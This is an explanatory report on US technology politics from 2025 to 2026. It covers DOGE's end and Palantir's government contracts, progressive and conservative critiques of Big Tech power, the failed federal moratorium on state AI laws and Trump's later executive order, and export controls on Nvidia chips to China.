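### How DOGE ended

Musk left the government at the end of May 2025. In November, the head of the government's personnel office said that DOGE no longer existed as a "centralized entity". Its temporary organisation legally expired on 4 July 2026, but the wider U.S. DOGE Service has no end date, and GAO notes that its staff and the agency teams could continue their work.

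*The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* (Hager, 2025) found that key DOGE members had taken permanent jobs at the Social Security Administration, including its top technology posts. Dudek told Hager that the team had behaved like people "who didn't know what they were doing". They spent their time looking for fraud that Musk and Trump had proclaimed, and ignored waiting times for disability claims. The permanent jobs probably matter more than DOGE's closure to anyone worried about oligarchy.

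### Palantir and the circle of money, contracts and data

Progressives think political money, appointments, data access and contracts can reinforce one another. The contractor they usually cite is Palantir, which makes software that combines and searches large collections of data.

Political donors can gain allies in office. Peter Thiel, Palantir's co-founder and chairman, gave $15 million to support JD Vance's 2022 Senate campaign, and Vance later became vice president. But Thiel did not fund Trump's 2024 campaign, and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, had been a Democratic donor.

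A company's friends in office can appoint people who know and like its products. Gregory Barbaccia, a former Palantir employee, became the federal government's chief information officer in January 2025. In May, The New York Times reported that at least three DOGE members had also worked at Palantir.

Officials can then create demand. In March 2025, Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data with one another. Palantir sells software that combines data from different agencies. The Times counted more than $113 million in federal spending on the company since Trump took office. In August, the Army signed an agreement that allows it to buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's software and services over ten years.

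Winning one government contract also makes it easier for a company to win the next. Once an agency has organised its records in one company's software, switching to another supplier means moving the data and retraining staff. In April 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave Palantir about $30 million for a system to track people it wants to deport. ICE held no open competition because it said no other company could deliver quickly enough. That was probably true, since Palantir had run ICE's case management system for years. Owners of such companies can spend some of their profits on politics.

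Each of these steps happened, but nobody has shown that one caused the next. Palantir first built ICE's case system under Barack Obama, and its government business grew under presidents of both parties. The company may win contracts because it has the best product. Better evidence for the circle would be a contract that Palantir won over a cheaper or superior rival after one of its former employees intervened.

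Palantir also denies that it is building a master database of Americans and says that its customers control their own data. If its account is right, the company gains income and a dependent customer, and the government can search people's records in one place. Much of the danger would then come from whoever controls the government, including a president who owes nothing to Thiel.

### AI Now's case against the industry

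*Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West 2025) makes the fullest progressive argument. It was published by the AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the industry's present direction. The report starts by arguing that the dominant way of building AI rewards whoever has the most computing power, data and specialists, all of which the big technology companies had already collected. New labs therefore depend on these companies. Microsoft backed OpenAI, while Amazon and Google backed Anthropic. Start-ups also need a way to reach customers. According to the report, this is why OpenAI offered to buy Chrome if a court forced Google to sell the browser.

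AI companies were losing a great deal of money in 2025, so they looked for subsidies and steady public contracts, often in policing and defence. Governments could use AI to justify cuts. The institute's chapter *Consulting the Record* argues that AI often serves as "austerity by another name", and that the people promoting a system may not care whether it works. A faulty program can still cut someone's benefits, and the person affected often can't see how the decision was made or challenge it.

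This last point is the most useful for understanding DOGE, because it explains how a weak tool could still serve a powerful user. The financial argument now looks weaker. The AI Now Institute saw no profitable uses of AI even "on the horizon" and called the boom a bubble, but Anthropic's revenue has since reached tens of billions of dollars a year. That revenue doesn't show that the company is profitable, but it does make the company less dependent on government money than the institute supposed. It also gives the company more to spend on politics, so people can still fear its power even though the forecast failed.

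The AI Now Institute's remedies go well beyond the disclosure rules that Anthropic supported in California. They include:

- banning some uses outright, such as setting prices or wages with surveillance data, or using AI to deny health insurance claims;
- keeping cloud companies out of the market for large AI models, and stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers;
- limiting the use of data for purposes other than the one it was collected for, and making companies delete models trained on wrongly obtained data;
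- banning companies that repeatedly break the law from selling AI to the government;
- requiring independent tests at every stage, from a model's development to its use;
- helping workers to bargain over AI, as a Pennsylvania public-sector union did when it won a worker board to oversee the state's use of generative AI.

The limit on reusing data most directly addresses what DOGE allegedly did, and the ban on repeat offenders could interrupt the flow of contracts. Separating cloud companies from AI models would do little to reduce Palantir's influence, which comes from its software and government customers.

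Many of these remedies need a federal enforcer, which for now means Trump's appointees. The institute reports that in January 2025 only the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau were known to have the technical staff to investigate AI, and that both teams had since shrunk considerably. A president with the power to ban contractors could also use it against companies that had merely annoyed him. The proposals for unions, state antitrust laws and private lawsuits don't depend on the administration, though they would probably work more slowly.

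The institute sees DOGE as a chance to organise. It calls the administration's closeness to technology and financial elites a possible "core vulnerability" and wants campaigners to exploit it. Tech Policy Press' *DOGE and the United States of AI* describes more than 1,400 "Hands Off" protests, where demonstrators called for Musk's removal and an end to DOGE. Bernie Sanders, who later wrote bills on AI ownership, drew large crowds on a "Fighting Oligarchy" tour.

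*Democrats Must Oppose the AI Industry* (Gyauch-Lewis and Moran, 2025) makes the electoral case for doing so. It cites a Quinnipiac poll in which households earning over $200,000 a year expected AI to do them more good than harm by three to one, while those earning under $50,000 expected more harm by two to one. Poorer Republicans also dislike Big Tech, so a campaign built on this income gap could reach them. Focusing on DOGE would make that harder, because it would mean asking them to blame a president many of them voted for.

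### Are the tech owners really a bloc?

Technology owners fight each other and the government. Musk has sued OpenAI, and in June 2025 he attacked Trump's budget bill so fiercely that Trump threatened to cancel his companies' contracts. Trump's officials continued antitrust cases against Google and Meta, but later that year judges refused to make Google sell Chrome and ruled for Meta.

Progressives can reply that rivals often want the same things from government, such as fewer state laws, more electricity and large contracts, and that their quarrels may not last. A photograph in spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026) shows Musk back outside the White House with Trump and Zuckerberg on 29 September 2026, after a meeting about AI. Still, the threat to Musk's contracts is hard to reconcile with the idea that the owners run the government, and fits better with a trade in favours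 in which the president can punish anyone who stops cooperating.

DOGE achieved much less than it claimed. Musk had spoken of cutting $2 trillion from the budget. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) found that DOGE claimed on its website to have saved $110 billion from contracts, grants and leases, some of it wrong or unsupported. GAO could not check how DOGE had calculated 96% of the grant savings. Of the 264 leases listed, 108 were already on their way to termination before DOGE existed. In the largest example GAO highlights, DOGE claimed $1.7 billion in savings from a military health contract that the Pentagon never ended or reduced.

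This is a strong objection to the view that DOGE was highly capable of taking over the state, but a weaker one to the narrower fear about data and staff. DOGE could fail to save money and still copy a database, drive out officials who resisted or help close an agency, and USAID did close. But missing records don't prove a plot. The AI Now Institute says that government data could help train AI models for Musk's companies, but also that it is unclear what DOGE's staff did with the data. So far, this justifies only an investigation.

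Conservatives add that progressives worried less when Silicon Valley was friendly with Democrats. Google executives often visited Obama's White House, and Biden did not warn of oligarchy until his last week in office. The charge is fair to many Democratic politicians but less fair to the movement's researchers. In 2023, AI Now was already arguing that AI concentrated power in Big Tech, and Biden's competition officials sued Amazon that year. The main change in 2025 was that this argument, which a few antitrust campaigners had made for years, became popular among Democrats once the owners of tech companies stood beside Trump. A majority of voters later told pollsters that his administration was too close to Big Tech.

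### Techno-feudalism on the right

Joel Kotkin, an American writer on cities and class whose work is popular with conservatives, published a book on "neo-feudalism" in 2020, well before technology leaders backed Trump. His October 2026 essay for spiked, a British magazine, starts with a private dinner attended by Trump, the Chinese president Xi Jinping and the leaders of big technology companies. Kotkin believes the companies held the real power at the dinner, although the press thought their leaders were paying their respects to political power. He compares the companies to the English barons who forced King John to accept Magna Carta. He describes Trump as "clearly cowed" and sees light supervision of AI as a gift to the companies, which fear a strong executive.

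Kotkin cites the companies' size as part of his evidence, writing that Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are each "worth more" than Italy or Canada. He seems to be comparing a company's total market value with a country's output in one year, which exaggerates the company's relative size. Italy can also make laws and tax and imprison people, which the companies cannot. His evidence is stronger when he points to the companies' control over information and over the new AI labs, many of which they partly own.

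Much of Kotkin's argument resembles AI Now's, and some of it comes from there. He quotes "one analyst" in MIT Technology Review as saying that "there is no AI without Big Tech". Kak and Myers West of AI Now wrote that article with Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal. Like them, Kotkin expects the AI bubble to burst and leave the established companies on top.

He disagrees with them about the oligarchs' politics. He says the industry remains Democratic outside a few defence and space companies, and employees of leading AI firms had given about $2 million to Democrats in 2026, almost ten times what they gave Republicans. A former Bay Area business leader tells him that chief executives go along with these politics because they "fear their employees". Progressives focus on the owners, and Musk alone spent about $290 million in the 2024 election. Both views can be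 right, since a company's staff may shape its products and culture while its owner decides whom to support in Washington.

Steve Bannon goes further than Kotkin in opposing the owners of tech companies, but he would give their power to Trump, whom progressives fear just as much. During Musk's quarrel with Trump in June 2025, Bannon urged the president to seize SpaceX under the Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to make AI companies report on their models.

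## The fight over blocking state AI laws

In the summer of 2025, Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders both opposed a plan in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years, and the plan failed. Republican governors, child-safety groups and AI safety advocates also opposed it, but the opponents did not all fear the same actor.

Preemption occurs when a federal law or order overrides state laws or stops states from making them. The Constitution places valid federal law above state law, so Congress can replace the states' AI rules with its own. States can go beyond the federal rules if Congress sets them as a floor, but not if it sets them as a ceiling. The 2025 proposal was a moratorium, which would have suspended state AI laws without any federal rules to replace them.

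### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

House Republicans put the moratorium into Trump's huge tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, with little public discussion. Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that opposition grew only after the House passed the bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, admitted that she voted for it without knowing it contained the moratorium.

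Senate Republicans planned to pass the bill through reconciliation, a procedure for budget bills that needs only a simple majority. A Senate rule keeps most non-budget matters out of such bills, so Senator Ted Cruz turned the ban into a funding condition. States that wanted more money from BEAD, a federal broadband programme, would have to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* puts the new money at $500 million. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said the wording put the whole $42 billion programme at risk. The text was hard enough to read that Bullock (2025), in *The AI moratorium*, had to publish a second legal explanation of the funding terms within a week.

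On 29 June, Cruz made a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who had objected to the plan. Under the terms Andrews describes in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*, the pause would last five years instead of ten, and states could still enforce laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses, though companies could challenge even those laws as too burdensome. The next day, a coalition of over 130 child safety and consumer protection organizations (2025) told Senate leaders it had "deep concerns" about the new version. Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office.

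Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium altogether. The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July. Thom Tillis, a Republican who had played little part in the dispute, cast the only vote against.

The fight was closer than the vote made it look. In *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst, who says Republican leaders wanted a unanimous vote to reunite their senators before the final budget vote. Chilson calls the outcome "a really close win" for the moratorium's opponents.

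By a rough count, the opponents probably had enough votes to remove the provision, but they could not lose many. Republicans had 53 seats, so the 47 senators on the Democratic side needed four Republicans to win without relying on the vice president to break a tie. Woolf names Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as rebels. Blackburn would have been the fourth, and Susan Collins, who backed the amendment, the fifth.

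The narrow majorities also gave individual Republicans unusual influence. According to CNN's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* (2025), Greene threatened to vote against the whole budget if the moratorium stayed in it. The House passed the final bill by 218 to 214, so two supporters could have defeated it by switching sides.

### Whom the opponents feared

Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, feared Congress even though their own party controlled it. In a letter, they praised Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but wrote that they "cannot support a provision that takes away states' powers to protect our citizens".

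Blackburn feared the technology companies, saying the moratorium could let Big Tech continue to "exploit kids, creators and conservatives". Parents worried about chatbots and social media, musicians worried about AI copies of their voices, and conservatives believed the platforms had silenced them. Her state, Tennessee, also had its own laws to defend, including one on AI-generated deepfakes.

Populists in Trump's MAGA movement named the same companies more angrily. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) reports that the activist Mike Davis told viewers of Bannon's show to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". Bannon told the Wall Street Journal that "you just can't let these tech bros not have any regulations for a decade".

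Many Democrats talked about the companies' owners. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) quotes Senator Ed Markey as saying that Congress would not sell out children and communities "to pad the pockets of Big Tech billionaires". Cantwell spoke less about the owners and more about consumer protection, such as state laws against robocalls.

People who worked on child safety worried about companies releasing products before anyone knows how they affect children. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas and a former school counsellor, said it was important that "we don't beta-test on our kids". Texas had just passed a law to protect children from AI, and its legislature would not meet in regular session again for nearly two years.

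AI safety advocates, who feared unregulated labs and AI itself, welcomed the result but had little influence on the public debate, in which hardly any politician mentioned catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz, one of these advocates, wrote that the decisive opposition had "essentially nothing to do with the things I worry most about".

Most of the opponents blamed Big Tech, but for different reasons. AP traces conservatives' distrust to what they saw as censorship during the COVID-19 pandemic and around elections. Markey's complaint was about wealth. A company that stopped moderating political speech might have won over some of Blackburn's supporters and alarmed some of Markey's.

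### Whom the supporters feared

Supporters of the moratorium feared both Democratic states and China, and often mentioned them together. Ryan Fournier, the chairman of Students for Trump, said the moratorium would stop "blue states like California and New York" from "handing our future to Communist China". When the moratorium failed, Cruz said that China, liberal politicians and "radical left-wing groups" would all be pleased.

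AI companies sell the same products across the country, so a company that has to change its model for California may find it cheaper to change it for everybody. Californian legislators could then in effect set the rules for Texans, who can't vote them out. Mowshowitz replies that the moratorium itself would have suspended laws already in force. If Congress could do that, it could wait until a state law caused real trouble before cancelling it. His argument is good in theory, but Congress passes so few technology laws that a company might wait years for help.

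Supporters also feared that companies would have to follow up to 50 different sets of rules while their Chinese rivals followed one. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted to free companies from "anti-innovation politicians". Eric Lucero, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota, answered that many other industries already cope with different state and local rules. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the moratorium, said everyone in the movement wanted to beat China but had "different prescriptions for doing so".

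The plan's backers made it easy to attack because they reinforced some opponents' suspicion that Big Tech was writing federal policy. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the plan was the top priority for major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. David Sacks supported it from inside the White House.

### The second attempt and Trump's order

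By November 2025, Republicans in Congress were again circulating draft text to block state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. House leaders considered adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but dropped the plan in early December after many of the same people objected.

The White House was preparing to act without Congress. A draft executive order leaked on 19 November, and Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), argues that state laws create a patchwork of 50 regimes, that some force companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some apply beyond the state's borders.

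A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump told federal officials to use powers they already had, or believed they had. Several missed their deadlines, as Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April.

| Tool | What the order required | What officials had done |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | The attorney general must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws | Set it up on 9 January 2026; joined a case against Colorado in April |
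| List of "onerous" laws | The commerce secretary must publish it by 11 March | Had not published it by late April |
| Broadband money | States on the list lose BEAD money that is not for building networks | Had issued no guidance by late June |
| Federal disclosure standard | The communications regulator must consider one that overrides state rules | Its deadline runs from publication of the list |
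| Law on deceptive practices | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must say when it overrides state laws on AI outputs | Asked for comments on a draft on 1 July, almost four months late |
| New legislation | White House advisers must draft a proposal | Published a framework on 20 March |

The order also required agencies to consider attaching conditions to their other grants. A state that had passed a conflicting AI law might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while it received the money.

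The lawsuits rest partly on a doctrine called the dormant commerce clause. The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between states, and courts have concluded from this that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it too heavily. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on how out-of-state farmers must house pigs if they want to sell pork there, so the federal government can't win simply by showing that a state's AI law affects companies elsewhere.

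The threat to withhold broadband money has a different weakness. Congress decides what states must do to receive federal funds, and officials generally can't add major conditions of their own. The Senate had removed a very similar condition from the budget five months before Trump's order. The order seems to allow for this problem, since it withholds the money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

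The FTC's part relies on an unusual argument that the federal ban on deceiving consumers overrides state laws that make companies change a model's truthful answers to avoid discrimination. According to this argument, such laws force companies to deceive their customers. This turns the fear of woke AI into a legal case for preemption. The argument depends on whether correcting for bias makes an answer less true, which people dispute.

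Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has challenged each of these steps. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), he says the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", and EPIC says the same about the FTC.

Trump also made an offer to some of the moratorium's opponents. His order said that a national law should protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyright and safeguard communities. The first three match Blackburn's "kids, creators and conservatives". The order also promised that the White House's proposal would not override state laws on child safety, data centres and state government purchasing. It would not reassure a governor who thought that states should decide such matters for themselves.

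### Pressure on the states in 2026

The order singled out only one state's AI law, Colorado's. The 2024 law required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination", for example when using AI in hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and the Justice Department joined the case in April 2026. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because it made companies prevent even unintended differences between groups and exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Sacks wrote that AI models "should not be required to alter truthful output to comply with DEI", according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The case put the Trump administration and Musk, two of the actors progressives most feared, on the same side.

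No court had ruled by 14 May, when Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a weaker law based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuit may have hurried the change, but it was probably not the only cause. Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, and the state had already delayed it.

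The threat to broadband money also had some effect before anyone had defined an "onerous" law. Broadband Breakfast's *Lutnick Aiming for Non-Deployment Guidance 'Over the Next Two Months'* reports that about $22 billion of the programme would be left after paying for networks. In Republican-governed Louisiana, AI bills stalled after the White House threatened the state's share, according to longform.social's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD*. The delay in issuing guidance may even have helped the administration, because a cautious legislature could not tell which bills would put its funding at risk.

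Other states kept passing AI laws. Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026) counts 29 states that had passed them by the middle of the year. It suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing laws without much reducing the number of laws. Some Republicans openly resisted. In the same month as Trump's order, Ron DeSantis of Florida proposed an "AI Bill of Rights" with parental controls on chatbots and limits on AI in mental health counselling.

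DeSantis's defiance matters because Trump had by then taken a side. Trump had said nothing specific about the moratorium during the fight over it, so Republican senators could oppose the plan without opposing him. Davis told AP that he had texted Trump to advise him to stay neutral. The December order gave the senators a clear party cue, but the argument continued. In January 2026, Bannon said the struggle over AI was "by far" the fiercest behind the scenes (Mitchell, 2026, *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*). In March, the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was still looking for a way to satisfy members worried about "not trampling state's rights".

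### Nothing agreed to take the moratorium's place

The opponents could work together in 2025 because they didn't have to agree on any AI policy. If the moratorium failed, Tennessee would keep its deepfake law, Texas its child-safety law, and California any laws its Democrats passed. A libertarian who wanted no AI rules could still vote to let each state decide. Mowshowitz points out that opponents of a bad bill can raise every objection to it, even those that aren't their main concern, whereas passing a good bill takes a very different coalition.

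Blackburn objected to blocking state laws before Congress had passed its own protections, but she had never opposed preemption in principle. On 18 March 2026, she released a draft national law called the Trump America AI Act. The law firm Alston & Bird found that it broadly matched the priorities of the White House framework, released two days later, but differed on copyright, developers' liability and repealing Section 230, the law that protects websites from lawsuits over users' posts. The White House wanted to leave copyright to the courts, so the two Republican plans differed on how to treat the "creators" in Blackburn's slogan, although both favoured a national standard.

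Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, tried to write a bill that both parties could support. Their June draft combined new duties for the largest labs with a three-year block on state rules for developing AI models. Much of the old coalition reunited to oppose it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) quotes Chip Roy, a very conservative Texas Republican, who called preemption a "non-starter". It also quotes the leaders of two unions, who gave the bill a "hard no" and said it would give free rein to "a handful of billionaires". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the bill "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

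AI safety advocates were in a more awkward position. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's independent audits but still thought states should lead. If Congress ever offered a strict enough bill, the coalition would probably split between groups that mainly fear AI labs, which would have something to gain from it, and groups that mainly fear the federal government, which would not.

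Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. In November, after Democrats won the House, Trahan proposed turning the bill's preemption clause into a federal minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. Many of the moratorium's opponents could accept that. But a federal minimum would do little for people who fear California, because the state could still set stricter rules that companies followed nationwide. By the end of November, Congress had passed no law overriding state AI rules.

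### Was it really fear of Big Tech?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who first proposed the moratorium, believes that "the animus surrounding Big Tech" was the deciding factor in its defeat. His account is useful because he was on the losing side, but blaming hostility to the companies is also more comfortable for him than blaming flaws in his idea.

The failed compromise is a better test of the opponents' motives. It halved the length of the pause and protected some laws on child safety and people's likenesses, so it should have satisfied many opponents if those issues were their main concern. Bannon and his allies still attacked it, which fits a broader distrust of the companies. But child-safety groups also rejected it, with good reason, since companies could still challenge the laws it was meant to protect. The deal's collapse therefore doesn't rule out child safety as the main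 motive for some opponents.

Support for states' rights explains the governors' letter better than fear of Big Tech does. It also explains why Roy rejected a draft that put new duties on the largest labs, although he may have disliked those duties too. It explains much less about the positions of Democrats, who often support national rules that override the states, and of Blackburn, who wanted a national law herself. Paxton also wanted a national law, as long as it was limited to matters such as national security and trade between states.

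Copyright looks like the weakest rival explanation for the opposition. It mattered to Blackburn, whose state has a large music industry, and her change of mind settled the outcome. But few of the other leading opponents made it their main argument, and the compromise failed even though it protected performers' likenesses.

Fear of Big Tech was probably the main reason a dispute about federal powers became a popular campaign, and it gave Bannon and Markey a common enemy. Fear alone was not enough to win, because the opponents needed at least four Republican senators. They could get them partly because child safety and states' rights gave conservatives respectable reasons to vote against their leaders. Public opinion also helped. Axios reported that in the December 2025 poll the Tech Oversight Project paid for, 57% of voters wanted states to be able to make their own AI rules and 24% wanted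 to stop them.

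## China and the sale of advanced chips

Fear of China leads some Republicans to want fewer rules for American AI companies and others to want more rules for those companies' most important supplier, Nvidia. Ted Cruz and Howard Lutnick argued that state AI laws would help China. Other Republicans, who fear China just as much, want to stop Nvidia, the American company that makes the leading AI chips, from selling its best products there.

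### Why the leader in AI might dominate the world

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article critical of the idea of such a race, describes three beliefs that spread in Washington after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The first was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people, was close. The second was that it would arrive suddenly, and the third was that whoever had it first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead that rivals could not close.

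The last belief depends heavily on the assumption that AI will improve very quickly. If it did, a country a few months ahead could make its rival's weapons and defences obsolete before the rival caught up. If progress were slower, the rival would have time to copy, steal or buy what it lacked.

Another version of the argument does not depend on AGI. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, made it in June 2026 in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (Feith, 2026). AI lets a government combine a person's voice recordings, location, purchases, friendships and medical records, and use them to track or coerce people individually. Feith fears that Beijing will use this ability to remove the last restraints on its own power, then export the system. He says the contest with China will decide whether AI serves "systems that restrain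 power" or "systems that concentrate power and stifle freedom".

In an essay against AI safety regulation, Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance" and concluded that the United States shouldn't hold its companies back. In response to the same danger, Dario Amodei proposed in a 2024 essay an "entente" of allied democracies that would develop AI quickly, restrict their rivals' access to the best chips, and offer authoritarian states a share of the benefits if they became liberal democracies.

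Feith holds both views. The sharper disagreement is about what winning means. David Sacks says that America wins if "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". On that view, a Chinese company that buys from Nvidia is one fewer customer for Huawei, China's leading chip designer. The China hawks, who want to deny Beijing advanced technology, think America wins by having far more computing power than China, and that every good chip sold to China shrinks that lead.

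Whether the US should sell advanced chips to China depends largely on how soon AI could become decisive. If that is only a few years away, China can't build enough chips of its own in time, and selling it American ones could be a serious mistake. If it is decades away, Huawei will probably catch up anyway, helped by the sales American companies lost. Transformer reports that several Trump officials doubted AGI was near, including Sriram Krishnan, who called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

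### How far behind China is in chips

Feith considers computing power China's weakest point. He cites estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, expects the United States to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. It expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, or 0.9% to 2.3% of the American total.

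China also gets chips illegally. Feith cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, by the end of 2025. This would be about a third of the computing power in China. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to move Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia.

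Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says he supports export controls, but not ones this tight. In The Business Standard's *Nvidia chief courts Republicans amid debate over accelerating AI competition*, he argues that offering Chinese buyers only weaker chips would drive them away without slowing Beijing down. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones although Washington never imposed comparable controls on those industries. His examples show that Beijing wants to be self-reliant whatever America does, but they don't rule out that controls strengthen its effort, since a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has more reason to buy from Huawei.

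### Trump's decisions on the H20 and H200

The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia later designed a weaker chip, the H20, for the Chinese market. The H20's fast memory makes it useful for running AI models on a large scale, though it is less suited to training them.

The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December, it also approved sales of the H200, which is much stronger than any chip China can make in quantity. It kept the ban on Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

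The Commerce Department attached fairly strict conditions to H200 sales, and China had received none of the chips by April 2026. Feith thinks Beijing may have been as responsible for this as Washington. Some Chinese officials may have wanted their labs to rely on Huawei, while some buyers may have been waiting for Blackwells or getting better chips in other ways. If so, Beijing either didn't fully share Sacks's view that buying American chips would make China dependent, or agreed with him and refused the chips for that reason.

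The administration also wanted to avoid a wider trade fight. In 2025, the Commerce Department briefly extended its restrictions on blacklisted Chinese companies to any firm in which they held at least a 50 percent stake. Feith says the administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate. Blacklisted companies could then buy through unlisted subsidiaries again.

Congress tried to limit the president's discretion with the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, championed it. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Nvidia successfully lobbied, with the White House's support, to remove the measure from the annual defence bill in 2025.

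Huang met Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee that December. Fortune (2025) reports that Mike Rounds of South Dakota called the meeting "a very healthy discussion" and said Nvidia hoped to compete in China again but accepted that controls mattered for national security. John Kennedy of Louisiana skipped it. Not all Senate Republicans agreed with the hawks at that point.

### Renting chips outside China

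Export controls traditionally apply when goods cross a border. But a Chinese AI company can get most of the benefit of advanced chips without importing them, by renting computing power over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia or even Virginia.

The Biden administration wrote a restriction on this in its last days, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide rules. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025 without formally replacing it, and apparently opened another gap by accident, because the rule had absorbed an older ban on selling advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad. Feith says that Chinese firms' subsidiaries in places such as Singapore could therefore buy servers full of Blackwell chips for months, although Trump had repeatedly said that Chinese buyers could not have them. The Commerce Department announced on 31 May 2026 that such sales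 needed a licence.

The department dealt with remote access in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains the main terms:

- A seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use its chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo.
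- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed. An H100 scores nearly 16,000, so the limit is about 760 of them.
- Data centres that already provided this much had 90 days to get a licence.
- Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand also need a licence, unless the customer is a qualifying company with its headquarters in the United States.

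Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a large Chinese customer's work between its buildings. The customer could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators. This would be awkward for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it could work for answering users' questions. The rule also depends on what the seller knows, so middlemen have a reason to hide who the customer is.

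The rule tightened policy towards China while abolishing most of what remained of Biden's framework, including controls on the export of model weights. The Commerce Department's export control bureau described the rule in its announcement as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS 2026). This is an unusual thing for an agency to announce, and it suggests disagreement inside the administration about who should control chip policy.

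### The defence bill and Huang's testimony

In July 2026, senators added three measures on chips to the must-pass defence bill (Chow, 2026).

| Measure | What it would do | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; restrict remote access; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | The president's freedom to change policy |
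| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips sent abroad | Smuggling |
| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan | China's ability to make its own chips |

The ban on Blackwells mostly writes Trump's stated policy into law. Congress's 30-day window could matter more, because it would apply to decisions like the one on the H200, which Trump made alone. Negotiators also softened the MATCH Act, which would now require ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have banned the work.

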